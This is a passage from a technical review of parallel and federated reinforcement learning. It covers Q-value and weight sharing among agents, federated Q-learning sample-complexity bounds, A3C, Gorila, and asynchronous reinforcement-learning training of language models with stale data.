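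When Grounds ran the agents on a cluster of networked computers, two agents that merged every 5,000 steps spent 36% of their time communicating, compared with 2.6% when they merged every 160,000 steps. Merges also took longer in larger groups. In a version of the task with 16,384 weights, the agents learned for about 30 milliseconds between merges. When one agent did all the merging, a merge took 33 milliseconds for two agents and 381 for sixteen. Spreading the additions across the agents reduced the time for sixteen to about 100 milliseconds. Even so, merging gave no speed-up in Mountain Car, where an agent could simulate about 60,000 steps in 0.35 seconds.

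Agents can also request Q-values when they need them instead of exchanging them at fixed intervals. In *A Q-values Sharing Framework for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning under Budget Constraint* (2020), an agent sends a request when it has rarely visited its current state. Another agent replies with its highest Q-value for that state only if it has updated that value many more times than the requesting agent has. Each agent has separate budgets for requests and replies.

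### Sending only the largest changes

*Parallel Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Grounds and Kudenko, 2007) reduced communication by having agents send only the weights that had changed most. A weight that has barely changed since the last exchange is hardly worth sending, because either the agent has not used it or it was already accurate. Large changes tend to occur when an agent enters a region that no other agent has explored.

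Each agent keeps a reference value θᵢ_ref alongside every weight θᵢ, so that it can tell how much the weight has changed. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. The agent sets all weights and reference values to zero (line 1).
2. Until time runs out, it takes one step in its simulation at a time and updates its weights by Sarsa(λ). The reference values stay as they are (lines 2–3).
3. Once it has taken p steps since its last message, it calculates the change Δᵢ = θᵢ − θᵢ_ref for every weight and selects a fixed number of weights with the largest changes, ignoring sign (lines 4–6).
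4. It sends the index and change of each selected weight to all the other agents, then sets the reference values of those weights to their current values (lines 7–10). Changes that it did not send remain and can accumulate until they are large enough.
5. It goes through the messages it has received. For each incoming change Δᵢ′, it calculates its own unsent change Δᵢ and then adds Δᵢ′ to the reference value (lines 11–14).
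6. If the two changes have different signs, or its own is zero, it adds Δᵢ′ to its weight (lines 15–16). If they have the same sign and the incoming change is larger, it sets its weight to the new reference value (lines 17–18). Otherwise it leaves the weight alone.

The last step prevents overshooting. Suppose a weight's true value is 0.6 and two agents both start from 0.2. The first has reached 0.6 and sends a change of +0.4. The second has reached 0.5, a change of +0.3. When it receives the first agent's change, it raises its reference value to 0.6 and, because 0.4 is larger than 0.3, also sets its weight to 0.6. Adding the two changes would have raised the weight to 0.9. If the incoming change had been only +0.1, the second agent would have kept its weight at 0.5 and raised its reference value to 0.3, leaving a change of +0.2 to send.

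Like private counts, adding incoming changes to the reference value also prevents an agent from passing on another agent's discovery as its own. But the rule keeps the larger of two similar changes instead of averaging them, so it does little to cancel out chance errors. The agents have to correct those by further learning.

The agents do not wait for one another. Grounds and Kudenko got the best results by spreading the messages out. With n agents, the first sends its first message after p/n steps, the second after 2p/n, and so on, and each then sends another every p steps. For example, with sixteen agents and a period of 1,600 steps, the group sends a message about every 100 steps. Differences in processor load disturb this pattern, but the method only needs the messages to stay fairly spread out.

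Grounds and Kudenko tested groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 agents on a cluster of Linux computers with 1 GHz processors and a 100-megabit network. In a 256-by-256 grid world with 16,384 weights, groups of 8 and 16 agents approached the optimal policy, about 800 steps per episode, much sooner than a single agent. Grounds's earlier method of merging all the weights had done much worse in a grid world of this size. Two agents reduced learning time by only about 20%, and 8 or 16 took as long as four to come close to the optimum. The new algorithm also sped up learning in Mountain Car, with 2,430 weights, where merging all the weights had not. In a pole-balancing task with a fixed time limit, larger groups learned better policies.

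None of the speed-ups was linear. Grounds and Kudenko attribute this to communication, which takes more time as agents are added, and identify the amount of information exchanged as the main limit on their cluster. Agents also duplicate work, because each learns about the whole task and two may discover the same thing before either can tell the other. Even in simulations where communication took no time, Grounds's visit-weighted merging fell short of a linear speed-up in Mountain Car when the agents merged every 250 steps.

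### What the scheme needs

Periodic exchange works when each agent has an independent copy of the same task. Such copies are easy to make in simulation, and Grounds accepts that simulation is the right setting for the method. The agents must also explore randomly to some extent, because identical agents that always make the same choices in a deterministic task would have no new information to share.

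A Q-value or weight must also mean the same thing for every agent, as with Tan's averaged tables. With tile coding, the agents need the same number of grids, with cells of the same size in the same positions. If one agent's grid is shifted, its 57th weight covers a different part of the task from another agent's 57th weight, so averaging the two makes no sense. Later methods that share gradients have the same requirement.

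Exchanging Q-values can go wrong when the agents interact. Suppose robots A and B now use the same doorway, so that each is the other's neighbour. Entering earns a reward of 1 if the other robot takes the detour and 0 if both enter, while the detour always earns 0.6. Over 100 passes, A enters 80 times and B enters 10 times, independently of each other. B takes the detour on 90% of passes, so entering gives A an average reward of 0.9. A takes the detour on only 20%, so entering gives B an average of 0.2. If the robots learn separately, A will settle on entering and B on the detour, for a combined reward of 1.6 per pass.

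If they merge their estimates by counts instead, they get

(80 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.2)/90 = 0.82

for entering. Both robots now prefer to enter, so they block each other and earn nothing. With private counts and no exploration, it takes 17 such passes for the merged value to fall below 0.6. Both then take the detour and earn 1.2 between them. The doorway is now empty, so a robot that tries it earns 1, and two such successes bring the value back above 0.6. At the next merge both robots go back to entering, and they block each other again.

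## What has been proved about averaging Q-values

Grounds measured how much time periodic merging saved in particular tasks. From 2022 onwards, researchers proved general bounds on the saving for federated Q-learning, a closely related scheme. In federated learning, many devices train one model by sending updates to a central server without sharing their raw data. In federated Q-learning, the updates are Q-tables, which the server averages.

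### The algorithm and its guarantee

The version that is easiest to analyse appears in Woo, Joshi and Chi (2023), in *The Blessing of Heterogeneity in Federated Q-Learning*. There are K agents, each with its own copy of the same Markov decision process, which has S states and A actions. Agent k keeps a table Qᵏ, and all the tables start out the same. At every step, each agent draws a next state s′ for every state s and action a, and updates every entry of its table:

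Qᵏ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵏ(s, a) + α [ r(s, a) + γ max_a′ Qᵏ(s′, a′) ]

This is the ordinary Q-learning update, with learning rate α and discount factor γ. After every τ steps, where τ is the synchronisation period, the server replaces all the tables with their average:

Qᵏ(s, a) ← (1/K) Σⱼ Qʲ(s, a)

The server returns the average Q-table after T steps, which include T/τ rounds of communication. Updating every entry at every step requires a simulator that can start from any state.

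Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that Q-values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and we want every entry of the final table to be within ε of its true value. Woo and colleagues proved that, with high probability, this takes each agent at most about

S A / ( K (1 − γ)⁵ ε² )

samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. K is in the denominator, so doubling the number of agents halves the number of samples each one needs. This is the linear speed-up. The theorem requires a learning rate proportional to K(1 − γ)⁴ε² and a synchronisation period of at most

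τ ≤ 1 + (1/α) · min{ (1 − γ)/(8γ), 1/K }

With at least about 1/(1 − γ) agents and a small enough ε, the longest permitted period is about 1/(K²(1 − γ)⁴ε²), and the number of rounds is about K/(1 − γ). The table shows how these quantities scale when γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. All hidden factors are set to 1, so only the ratios between rows are meaningful.

| Agents | Steps per agent | Longest period | Rounds |
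|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 20 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 200 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

With ten times as many agents, each does a tenth of the work, but there are ten times as many rounds. Since every agent sends its table in every round, the group sends a hundred times as many tables.

The best bound for a lone Q-learner, which Woo and colleagues take from Li and colleagues, has (1 − γ)⁴ where their own bound has (1 − γ)⁵. In the table's units, the lone learner's bound is 1,000,000 steps, the same as the bound for each of ten agents, so the theorem guarantees a saving only for groups of more than about ten. This limit almost certainly comes from a loose proof, because with K = 1 the algorithm is ordinary Q-learning, for which the better bound holds. A lone Q-learner is also an easy benchmark to beat. According to Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical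 Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, standard versions of Q-learning need more samples than necessary in some settings, while methods that first estimate the transition probabilities can reach the minimum.

### Why averaging helps, and why it cannot wait too long

Woo and colleagues split the error of the average table into three parts. The first is what remains of the initial error, which is multiplied by 1 − α at every step. The second is noise from the randomly drawn next states. The third is error inherited from the estimated values of later states. Because the K agents draw their next states independently, their noise partly cancels in the average, and the bound on the remaining noise is proportional to √(α/K).

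Because averaging cancels some of the noise, agents can use a larger learning rate α, and so learn faster, with about the same precision. For example, if the update targets for a Q-value are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, one agent with α = 0.01 ends up with an estimate whose standard deviation is about 0.071, and takes 69 updates to halve its initial error. If ten agents with α = 0.1 average their estimates, the standard deviation is about 0.073, and the initial error halves after about seven updates per agent.

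Agents need to average during learning, not just at the end, because the update uses the maximum of noisy estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0.5, and each agent independently estimates each action's value as 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. An agent's higher estimate is then 0.6 three times out of four, so on average it values the state at 0.55. Averaging these values over a thousand agents still gives about 0.55, because the agents share the same upward bias. If the agents average their Q-values before taking the maximum, both estimates are close to 0.5, and so is the maximum. Agents that go too long without averaging build shared overestimates into their tables. These matter more in a large group, where averaging leaves little noise.

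One way to avoid the problem is to keep the server's latest table fixed during each round, as in *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (Maity and Mitra, 2026). Each agent uses its samples to estimate the transition probabilities, computes one update from those estimates, and sends it to the server. All the agents therefore take the maximum over the same table, and the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the number of agents and samples.

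Maity and Mitra designed the method for groups in which a small fraction q of the agents may send false updates. The server divides the agents into groups, averages the updates within each, and takes the median of the averages. With M agents and T samples each, the error is of the order of

1/√(MT) + √(q/T)

times a factor that depends on γ. If 1% of the agents are adversarial, the two terms are equal at 100 agents. Beyond that point further agents help less and less, because the second term stays at a tenth of a lone agent's error. It still goes to zero as every agent collects more samples.

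The linear speed-up also extends to tasks without a discount factor, where the aim is the highest average reward per step. *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (Jiao, Woo and colleagues, 2026) gave the first federated Q-learning algorithm for this setting. With M agents, the number of samples per agent falls as 1/M, and the number of communication rounds does not depend on M. However, halving ε multiplies the number of samples in its bound by eight, compared with four in the discounted case.

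### Agents that explore different places

A real robot follows a path and updates one Q-value at each step, because it cannot sample every state and action at will. Woo and colleagues also analysed this asynchronous case, in which each agent collects data with its own fixed policy, called its behaviour policy. The agents face the same dynamics but visit states with different frequencies.

An earlier guarantee, by Khodadadian and colleagues (2022), assumed that every agent tries every action in every state. It also showed a linear speed-up, but that describes only how the bound changes with the number of agents, and the bound itself was very loose. According to Woo and colleagues' comparison, it is better than the bound for a single agent only when there are more than about S⁶A⁴/(1 − γ)⁵ agents. For a task with 10 states, 2 actions and γ = 0.9, that is more than a trillion agents.

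Woo and colleagues' new bound requires only that the agents cover everything between them. Let μ be the share of steps that the group as a whole spends on its least-visited state and action. With equal averaging, each agent needs about

C / ( K μ (1 − γ)⁵ ε² )

samples, where C measures how unevenly the agents divide the work. It is the largest ratio of one agent's visiting rate, for any state and action, to the group's average rate. The robots in the north and south wings could therefore learn the whole building together, though neither could alone.

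C is 1 when all the agents have the same state distribution, and it can be as large as K when only one agent visits some state-action pair. When C equals K, it cancels the speed-up, because equal averaging dilutes the one Q-value based on experience of that pair, as it did for Tan's and Grounds's agents.

Woo and colleagues remove C from the bound with what they call importance averaging. For each state and action, the server gives agent k a weight proportional to

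(1 − α)^(−Nₖ)

where Nₖ is the number of times the agent has visited that entry since the last exchange. After Nₖ updates, the old value makes up a share (1 − α)^Nₖ of the agent's estimate, so an agent's weight rises as that share falls. Take the earlier example in which one agent raises a merged value of 0.45 to 0.6 and the other never updates it. If the first agent made ten visits and α = 0.1, the weights are 74% and 26%. The new merged value is 0.56, which lies between the plain average and the result of Grounds's visit-weighted rule. Importance averaging also limits the damage from a few unlucky visits, a weakness of Grounds's rule, because an agent with one visit gets hardly more weight than an agent with none.

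The resulting bound is the same as if the server had learned from all the agents' raw data, apart from logarithmic factors and a start-up term. The agents must send their visit counts as well as their Q-values, which doubles the size of each message.

Woo and colleagues tested the two rules on a task with 2 states and 20 actions. Each of 20 agents always took a different action, so only one agent had experience of each entry in the table. With a period of 50 steps, both rules converged to the right values, but importance averaging was much faster because, by a rough calculation, it removes about 11% of an entry's initial error per exchange, while equal averaging removes about 5%. The calculation uses the experiment's learning rates, which Woo and colleagues tuned separately for each rule, and the roughly 25 visits an agent makes to each of its two entries per period.

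The best period between exchanges also depended on the averaging rule. When the agents exchanged after every step, the two rules differed little. Equal averaging got worse as the period grew. Importance averaging improved up to a period of 50 steps, then got worse at 75 and 100 because the averaged estimates became too variable.

### Reward lost while learning

These bounds cover the accuracy of the final table but not the reward the agents lose while learning, which matters if the agents are already doing useful work. This loss is usually measured as regret, the total difference between the reward an optimal policy would have earned and the expected reward of the agents' policies. Agents with fixed behaviour policies never act on what they learn, so their regret keeps growing at the same rate.

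In *Federated Q-Learning* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2023), the server chooses how the agents explore. Each of M agents has an independent copy of a task with episodes of H steps. The server starts with the highest possible Q-values and adds a bonus that shrinks as visits accumulate, so rarely tried actions keep high values. All the agents follow the policy that is best under these optimistic values. At the end of a round, each agent reports how often it visited each entry and the average value of the states that followed. Only the server keeps running totals, so it counts each visit only once.

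After each of the M agents has taken T steps, the total regret of the better of the two algorithms is at most on the order of √(H³SAMT), provided T is large enough to outweigh a start-up term that grows with M. Total regret is therefore proportional to √(MT), whereas it would be proportional to M√T if the agents learned separately. With 100 agents, sharing cuts the regret by a factor of ten, both for the group and for each agent.

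The agents also communicate less often as they learn more. A round ends when any agent's visits to some entry during the round reach the group's previous total for that entry divided by MH(H + 1), rounded down but never less than one. With 10 agents and episodes of 5 steps, the divisor is 300, so an entry with 30,000 past visits can receive up to 100 more from each agent before the round ends. Because the rounds lengthen in proportion to past experience, communication grows only with the logarithm of T, whereas in comparable earlier algorithms it grew in proportion to T.

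### Agents whose environments differ

Differences in dynamics have the opposite effect from differences in exploration. *On the Convergence Rates of Federated Q-Learning across Heterogeneous Environments* (Wang, Yang and Su, 2024) studies the synchronous algorithm with equal averaging when agents share the same rewards but each has its own transition probabilities. The target is the optimal Q-table of an average environment, whose transition probabilities are the mean of the agents'. A number κ measures how far any agent's probabilities are from that mean.

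Their lower bound uses a very simple example, with two states and only one available action. For half of the agents the action leaves the state unchanged, and for the other half it always switches to the other state. Let the reward be 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, with γ = 0.9. The true values are then:

| Environment | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| State never changes | 10 | 0 |
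| State always switches | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| Average of the two environments | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Average of the two sets of values | 7.63 | 2.37 |

Agents that average after every step converge to the correct values, 5.5 and 4.5. Agents that first learn to the end and then average get 7.63 and 2.37. If agents average at intervals during learning, each one moves towards its own environment's values until the server next averages them. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 20 steps between exchanges, the averages settle at 6.0 and 4.0. Nothing in this example is random, so more data would not reduce the error. Cutting the learning rate to 0.01 brings the averages to 5.54 and 4.46, but makes learning about ten times slower.

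Whether this drift matters depends on how it compares with the noise. Wang and colleagues proved that the linear speed-up survives, with the same sample complexity as for identical environments, as long as K(τ − 1) is below a threshold of about

1 / ( κ ε (1 − γ)² )

For γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and κ = 0.5, and again ignoring constants, the threshold is 2,000. Twenty agents could then take about 100 steps between exchanges, compared with 2,500 in identical environments. Above the threshold, the number of samples each agent needs is about

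S A κ τ / ( (1 − γ)³ ε )

K has disappeared from this expression, so extra agents no longer reduce the work, and longer periods increase it.

The two-state example shows that a better proof could not remove the problem, because with a constant learning rate the error in that example cannot fall faster than in proportion to τ/((1 − γ)T). Since T/τ is the number of rounds, only the number of rounds matters in the long run. *Personalized Multi-Agent Average Reward TD-Learning via Joint Linear Approximation* (2026) also concludes from this line of work that several updates within a round may bring no eventual gain.

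In experiments with 20 agents, each in its own random 5-by-5 maze, the error fell quickly, then rose before levelling off. Longer periods between averaging led to larger final errors. When all the agents had the same maze, the error did not rebound. A very small constant learning rate also prevented the rebound, but the error fell only from about 100 to 24 in 20,000 steps. Starting with a learning rate of 0.05 and switching to the small one when the rebound began, after 5,550 steps, brought the error down to 2.75. Wang and colleagues leave open how to predict when to switch.

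Even perfect convergence to the average environment may be of little use to the agents. The two robots with different neighbours, for which entering the doorway was worth 0.9 and 0.2, would agree on 0.55 and both take the detour. This would still be a success under the theorem, where error is the distance to the average environment's Q-table, not the reward that any agent loses by using it. For this reason, some recent work replaces the single shared solution with personalised learning, in which agents cooperate but keep their own estimates.

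### Federated Sarsa

Mangold, Berthier and Moulines (2026) extended the theory to Sarsa, an on-policy method, in *Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents*, first posted in December 2025. Their agents may differ in both transitions and rewards. Each agent represents its Q-values as a weighted sum of fixed features, so the results are not limited to tables. During a round, all the agents follow the same policy and update their weights by Sarsa. The server then averages the weights and derives a new policy from them, using a Boltzmann distribution like the one Tan's hunters used.

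The main noise term in the error falls as 1/N with N agents, which gives a linear speed-up when the required accuracy is high and the agents are not too different. Another error term grows with the number of local steps and with the differences between the agents. This term is zero if the agents exchange Q-values after every step. It is also zero if only their rewards differ, because the ways they drift apart then cancel out in the average.

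Mangold and colleagues showed that federated Sarsa converges to the point at which the agents' expected updates cancel out. An earlier analysis had compared the algorithm with the solution for the average environment, which is a different point, and found an error that never went away. The two points differ because an on-policy method weights each state by how often the agents visit it. Suppose robots A and B follow the same policy, but A reaches the doorway three times as often because their buildings differ. The shared value of entering is then (3 × 0.9 + 0.2)/4 = 0.725, while in the average environment it is 0.55. The distance between the shared solution and the one an agent would reach alone is at most proportional to the differences in transitions and rewards.

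In experiments on small random tasks, half of the agents learned in one environment and half in another. Their Q-values came close to the new limit point but stayed far from the average environment's solution. Larger groups, up to 100 agents, were more accurate when agents took 1 or 100 local steps per round, but with 10,000 local steps the bias dominated the error.

However, the proof requires the policy to change very little when the Q-values change. Analyses of Sarsa commonly make this assumption because the algorithm may otherwise fail to settle. With three actions, even the most favourable constants require a Boltzmann temperature above roughly 240. At that temperature, an agent chooses an action only 0.4% more often than another whose Q-value is 1 lower. The guarantee therefore covers agents that act almost at random, and is of little use for those that exploit what they have learned.

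### One fixed environment per agent

All these theorems assume that each agent learns in an environment that no other agent can affect. Wang and colleagues describe their environments as "heterogeneous yet independent", and Zheng and colleagues give each agent an independent copy of the task. The environments may differ, but they do not change as the agents learn.

The proofs assume that the agents' samples are independent, because the noise cancels only if they are. Agents in one environment may experience the same random events, such as a blocked corridor that delays them all. If the noise of every pair of agents has a correlation of 0.2, the average over 100 agents is about as noisy as the average over five independent ones.

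Second, the target has to stay fixed. When agents interact, every exchange of Q-values changes their policies, which moves the target. This happened to the two robots that shared one doorway. They needed different Q-tables, so a shorter synchronisation period, which keeps the tables close together, would not have helped.

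## Asynchronous sharing of gradients

The results on averaging Q-values apply to tables and to weighted sums of fixed features. Neural networks are harder to train, because each parameter affects the values of many states at once. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained neural networks with several learners that share one set of parameters. Each learner acts in its own copy of the environment, computes a parameter update from its last few steps, and applies it without waiting for the others. Grounds and Kudenko's agents did not wait for one another either, but each kept its own weights and sent only the largest changes.

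### One learner's loop

The learners are threads, which run side by side on one computer and share its memory. Mnih and colleagues tried the scheme with one-step Q-learning, one-step Sarsa, n-step Q-learning (which adds up several rewards before using an estimated value) and an actor-critic method. The actor-critic version, called asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), worked best.

An actor-critic agent learns two things. The actor is the policy π(a | s; θ), which gives the probability of each action in state s for parameters θ. The critic V(s; θ_v) estimates the discounted reward the agent will collect from s if it follows that policy. Each learner repeats the following loop:

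1. It copies the shared parameters θ and θ_v into its own working parameters θ′ and θ_v′.
2. It follows the policy π(a | s; θ′) for five steps, or fewer if the episode ends.
3. It sets R to 0 if the episode has ended, and otherwise to the critic's value for the state it has reached.
4. It goes back through its steps, latest first. For each step i, it replaces R with r_i + γR and adds to two running totals:

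   dθ ← dθ + ∇ log π(a_i | s_i; θ′) · (R − V(s_i; θ_v′))

   dθ_v ← dθ_v + ∇ (R − V(s_i; θ_v′))²

5. It uses the totals to change the shared parameters, clears them, and starts again.

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters makes a quantity rise fastest. The difference R − V is the advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than the critic's prediction. Moving θ along dθ makes an action more likely if its advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative. Moving θ_v against dθ_v brings the critic's prediction closer to R. A3C also gives the actor a small bonus for randomness to keep it from settling on one action too soon.

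Suppose γ = 0.9, and a learner collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1 before reaching a state that the critic values at 0.5. Calculated backwards from that state, R is 1.45 for the third step, 1.305 for the second and about 1.17 for the first. If the critic values the first state at 1, the first action has an advantage of about 0.17, and the update makes it slightly more likely. The reward affects all three steps in one pass, whereas the hunters in Tan's experiment replayed successful episodes from beginning to end.

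The threads write to the shared parameters without locks, so no thread has to wait while another writes, but an update is occasionally lost. If two threads read a parameter as 0.50, and one adds 0.10 while the other adds 0.05, the parameter ends up at 0.60 or 0.55, depending on which thread writes last, instead of 0.65. Adding up gradients over five steps before writing makes such collisions rarer.

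### Steady training without a replay memory

A single agent's consecutive steps are similar, so its updates all push the network in a similar direction. The usual remedy, used in the deep Q-network (DQN), was a replay memory, which mixes recent steps with older ones. But an older policy produced the stored data, so replay works only with off-policy algorithms.

Parallel learners provide a similar mixture of experience without storing anything, because they are likely to be in different parts of the game at the same time. If any two of sixteen consecutive updates from one learner have a correlation of 0.9, the average of all sixteen has 91% of the variance of a single update, compared with 6% for sixteen independent updates. Mnih and colleagues also gave the learners in the value-based methods different rates of random exploration to vary their experience more. Because the data are recent,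 on-policy methods such as Sarsa and actor-critic can use them too.

In tests on five games with 50 learning rates and random starting points, almost no run with a reasonable learning rate collapsed. This supports the claim that training was stable, though the experiments do not show that reduced correlation was the cause. A3C uses each step once and discards it, so Mnih and colleagues expected replay of old data to help where interacting with the environment takes a lot of time or resources.

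### Gorila

*Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea of many learners updating one network, using a system called Gorila that ran DQN on a cluster. In the experiments, 100 learners each had a copy of the game and a replay memory. Each learner sampled transitions from its own memory, computed a gradient, and sent it to a parameter server, a group of 31 machines that held the current parameters. The learners exchanged nothing else. The server discarded gradients that were too old, and each learner discarded gradients from transitions with unusually large errors.

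Nair and colleagues tested Gorila on 49 games for the Atari 2600 home console, with the screen image as input. When play began from positions that a human player had reached, Gorila beat DQN on 41 games after at most 6 days of training, compared with 12 to 14 days for DQN on one graphics processor (GPU). It passed DQN's best score within 12 hours on 23 games and within 36 hours on 38. This difference between games probably explains why Nair and colleagues describe Gorila as roughly ten times faster on most games, while Mnih and colleagues mention that it was over 20 times faster on many.

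Gorila needed a lot of hardware and data to train quickly. According to *Accelerated Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Gorila's speed-up was less than proportional to the number of machines, and it needed more experience than ordinary DQN. A3C avoids network traffic between machines by running all its learners on one machine.

### Results on Atari games

Mnih and colleagues trained A3C on 57 Atari games, using 16 processor cores and no GPU. In the table, 0% is the score of random play and 100% is the score of a professional human tester. Prioritized DQN is a version of DQN that replays surprising transitions more often. The recurrent version of A3C has a network with short-term memory.

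| Method | Training | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 8 days, GPU | 121.9% | 47.5% |
| Gorila | 4 days, 100 machines | 215.2% | 71.3% |
| Prioritized DQN | 8 days, GPU | 463.6% | 127.6% |
| A3C | 1 day, 16 cores | 344.1% | 68.2% |
| A3C | 4 days, 16 cores | 496.8% | 116.6% |
| A3C, recurrent | 4 days, 16 cores | 623.0% | 112.6% |

A3C had the best mean score with half the training time, but prioritized DQN had a better median. A few very high scores raise A3C's mean. In the game Atlantis, recurrent A3C scored about 66 times the human level, which alone contributes about 115 percentage points to its mean of 623%. In the racing game Enduro, recurrent A3C did no better than random play.

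### Saving time and saving data

Mnih and colleagues measured the benefit of adding learners by dividing the time each algorithm took to reach a fixed score with one thread by the time it took with more. They averaged the speed-ups over seven games.

| Threads | One-step Q-learning | One-step Sarsa | n-step Q-learning | A3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
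| 4 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 13.3 | 13.1 | 10.7 | 6.9 |
| 16 | 24.1 | 22.1 | 17.2 | 12.5 |

Sixteen threads can collect at most about 16 times as much experience per hour as one, so if the total experience needed stays the same, they can speed up training by at most about 16 times. A3C's 12.5-fold speed-up is below that limit, so it is not evidence that sharing reduced the total experience needed.

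One-step Q-learning exceeded the limit. Its speed-up of 24.1 implies that sixteen learners together needed at most 16/24.1, or about two thirds, of the experience that one learner needed. In the learning curves, the one-step methods also reached a given score with less data when more learners were running. Mnih and colleagues suggest that multiple threads reduce a bias in one-step methods, but they did not test this explanation separately.

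### Stale gradients and synchronous updates

While a learner takes its five steps, other learners change the shared parameters. Its gradient is then stale because the learner computed it for the old parameters.

Suppose a single parameter θ should reach 1, and each learner adds a correction of α(1 − θ), with α = 0.5. If three learners update θ in turn, starting from 0 and each reading the latest value, they move it to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875. If all three read 0 before any of them writes, each adds 0.5 and θ ends up at 1.5. If all three then read 1.5 in the next round, each subtracts 0.25 and θ falls to 0.75.

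When n learners act in unison like this, each round multiplies the error by 1 − nα. With three learners, θ overshoots but still converges. With four, it alternates between 0 and 2, and with five, the error grows every round. Halving α doubles the number of learners at which convergence fails. Real threads seldom read in unison, so this is close to a worst case.

Synchronous methods avoid the problem by making each learner wait for the others before the parameters change. In the example, the three learners would average their corrections and move θ once, to 0.5. *Efficient Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clemente, Castejón and Chandra, 2017) applies this to actor-critic learning. Its program keeps one copy of the parameters and runs 32 copies of the game. The policy chooses actions for all 32 at once, and after five steps the program makes one update from the resulting 160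 transitions, which all come from the current policy. Batching also suits GPUs, which work best on many inputs at a time.

The synchronous method trained in 12 to 15 hours on a GPU, compared with four days on 16 cores for A3C. It scored higher than A3C on 8 of 12 games, but the comparison is loose because the evaluations started from different positions. It also matched or beat GA3C, a GPU version of A3C, on all nine games both had played. GA3C's training was unstable because it puts experience in a queue, and any experience still there when the parameters change comes from an old policy.

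Increasing the batch size also has a limit. Clemente and colleagues raised the learning rate in proportion to the number of game instances running at once. With up to 128 instances, scores after a given amount of experience were mostly similar, and training was faster. With 256, training diverged in three of the four games tested.

### Language models

A synchronous system wastes little time waiting when all steps take about equally long, as in an Atari game. It wastes much more when training a large language model. Here the policy is the model, the state is a question plus the text written so far, and an action adds one token (a word or part of one). The reward often depends on whether the final answer is correct. Some answers are far longer than others, so processors that finish early sit idle until the longest answer is done.

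*BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) calls asynchronous training the standard way to scale reinforcement learning for language models. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from November, still describes alternating between generation and training as common. A compromise is to overlap the two stages but keep the data on-policy, as in *RolloutPipe* (2026).

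Unlike A3C's workers, the generators in these systems share experience rather than gradients. They produce answers with a recent copy of the model, and a separate trainer computes the gradients and sends back new parameters. The trainer computes each gradient at its current parameters, but from answers that an older policy produced.

Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, limit how old the answers can be. A generator may start a new answer only if

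⌊(N − 1)/B⌋ ≤ v + L

where N is the number of answers so far, including the new one, B is the number the trainer uses per update, v is the number of updates made, and L is the maximum lag. The brackets mean rounding down. With B = 100, v = 10 and L = 4, the generators can start up to 1,500 answers, of which the trainer has already used 1,000.

Fu and colleagues also changed the training objective. The usual method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), stops rewarding a change once the new policy has moved too far from the policy that produced the data. This limits how much the model can learn from old data. Suppose the old policy gave a good token a probability of 0.2, and the current policy gives it 0.3. The ratio is 1.5, already above a typical limit of 1.2, so PPO does not raise the probability further. Their objective instead measures the change from a recent policy, so the ratio starts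 at 1. It accounts for the age of the data separately, by multiplying the update by an importance weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5.

The table shows a model's scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after training with different limits on lag. The score for synchronous training was 42.0.

| Maximum lag (updates) | Standard PPO | Changed objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
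| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

The correction makes moderately old data usable, but very old data still do harm. With standard PPO, a lag of 4 did worse than a lag of 8, so individual figures may be partly due to chance. Asynchronous training of this 1.5-billion-parameter model took 14.8 hours, compared with 41.0 hours for the synchronous version of the same system. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it took 31.1 hours instead of 51.1, with almost the same final score.

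Another way to keep data fresh is to replace the generators' parameters in the middle of an answer. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) does this, so the early tokens of a long answer come from an older policy than the later ones. The paper expresses learning speed as improvement per sample multiplied by samples per hour, the same distinction between data and time as in the Atari experiments. Its system learned about twice as fast as a conventional one, entirely because it produced samples faster, though the conventional system's speed was partly an estimate. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared PipelineRL's approach with alternating phases of generation and training, and found that it also raised the level that performance eventually approached. Maximum lags of 4 and 8 updates worked equally well.

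Importance weights become unreliable for long answers. If the current policy makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely than the old one did, the weight for the whole answer is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and that answer dominates the update. Piché and colleagues cap the weights at 5, and *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) proposes another kind of cap. Old data also bias the critic towards the values of the old policy. According to Zhao and colleagues, earlier corrections for language models ignored this problem.

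The learning rate matters as much as the lag. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained small language models without correcting for old data, and varied the learning rate and the synchronisation period (the number of updates between deliveries of new parameters to the generators). Training collapsed when the product of the two was too large. In the main experiments, runs were stable up to a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed from 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. Whether the three learners overshot also depended on a product, nα, but their gradients were stale, whereas here only the data were. Some runs improved before they collapsed, so early progress was a poor guide to stability.

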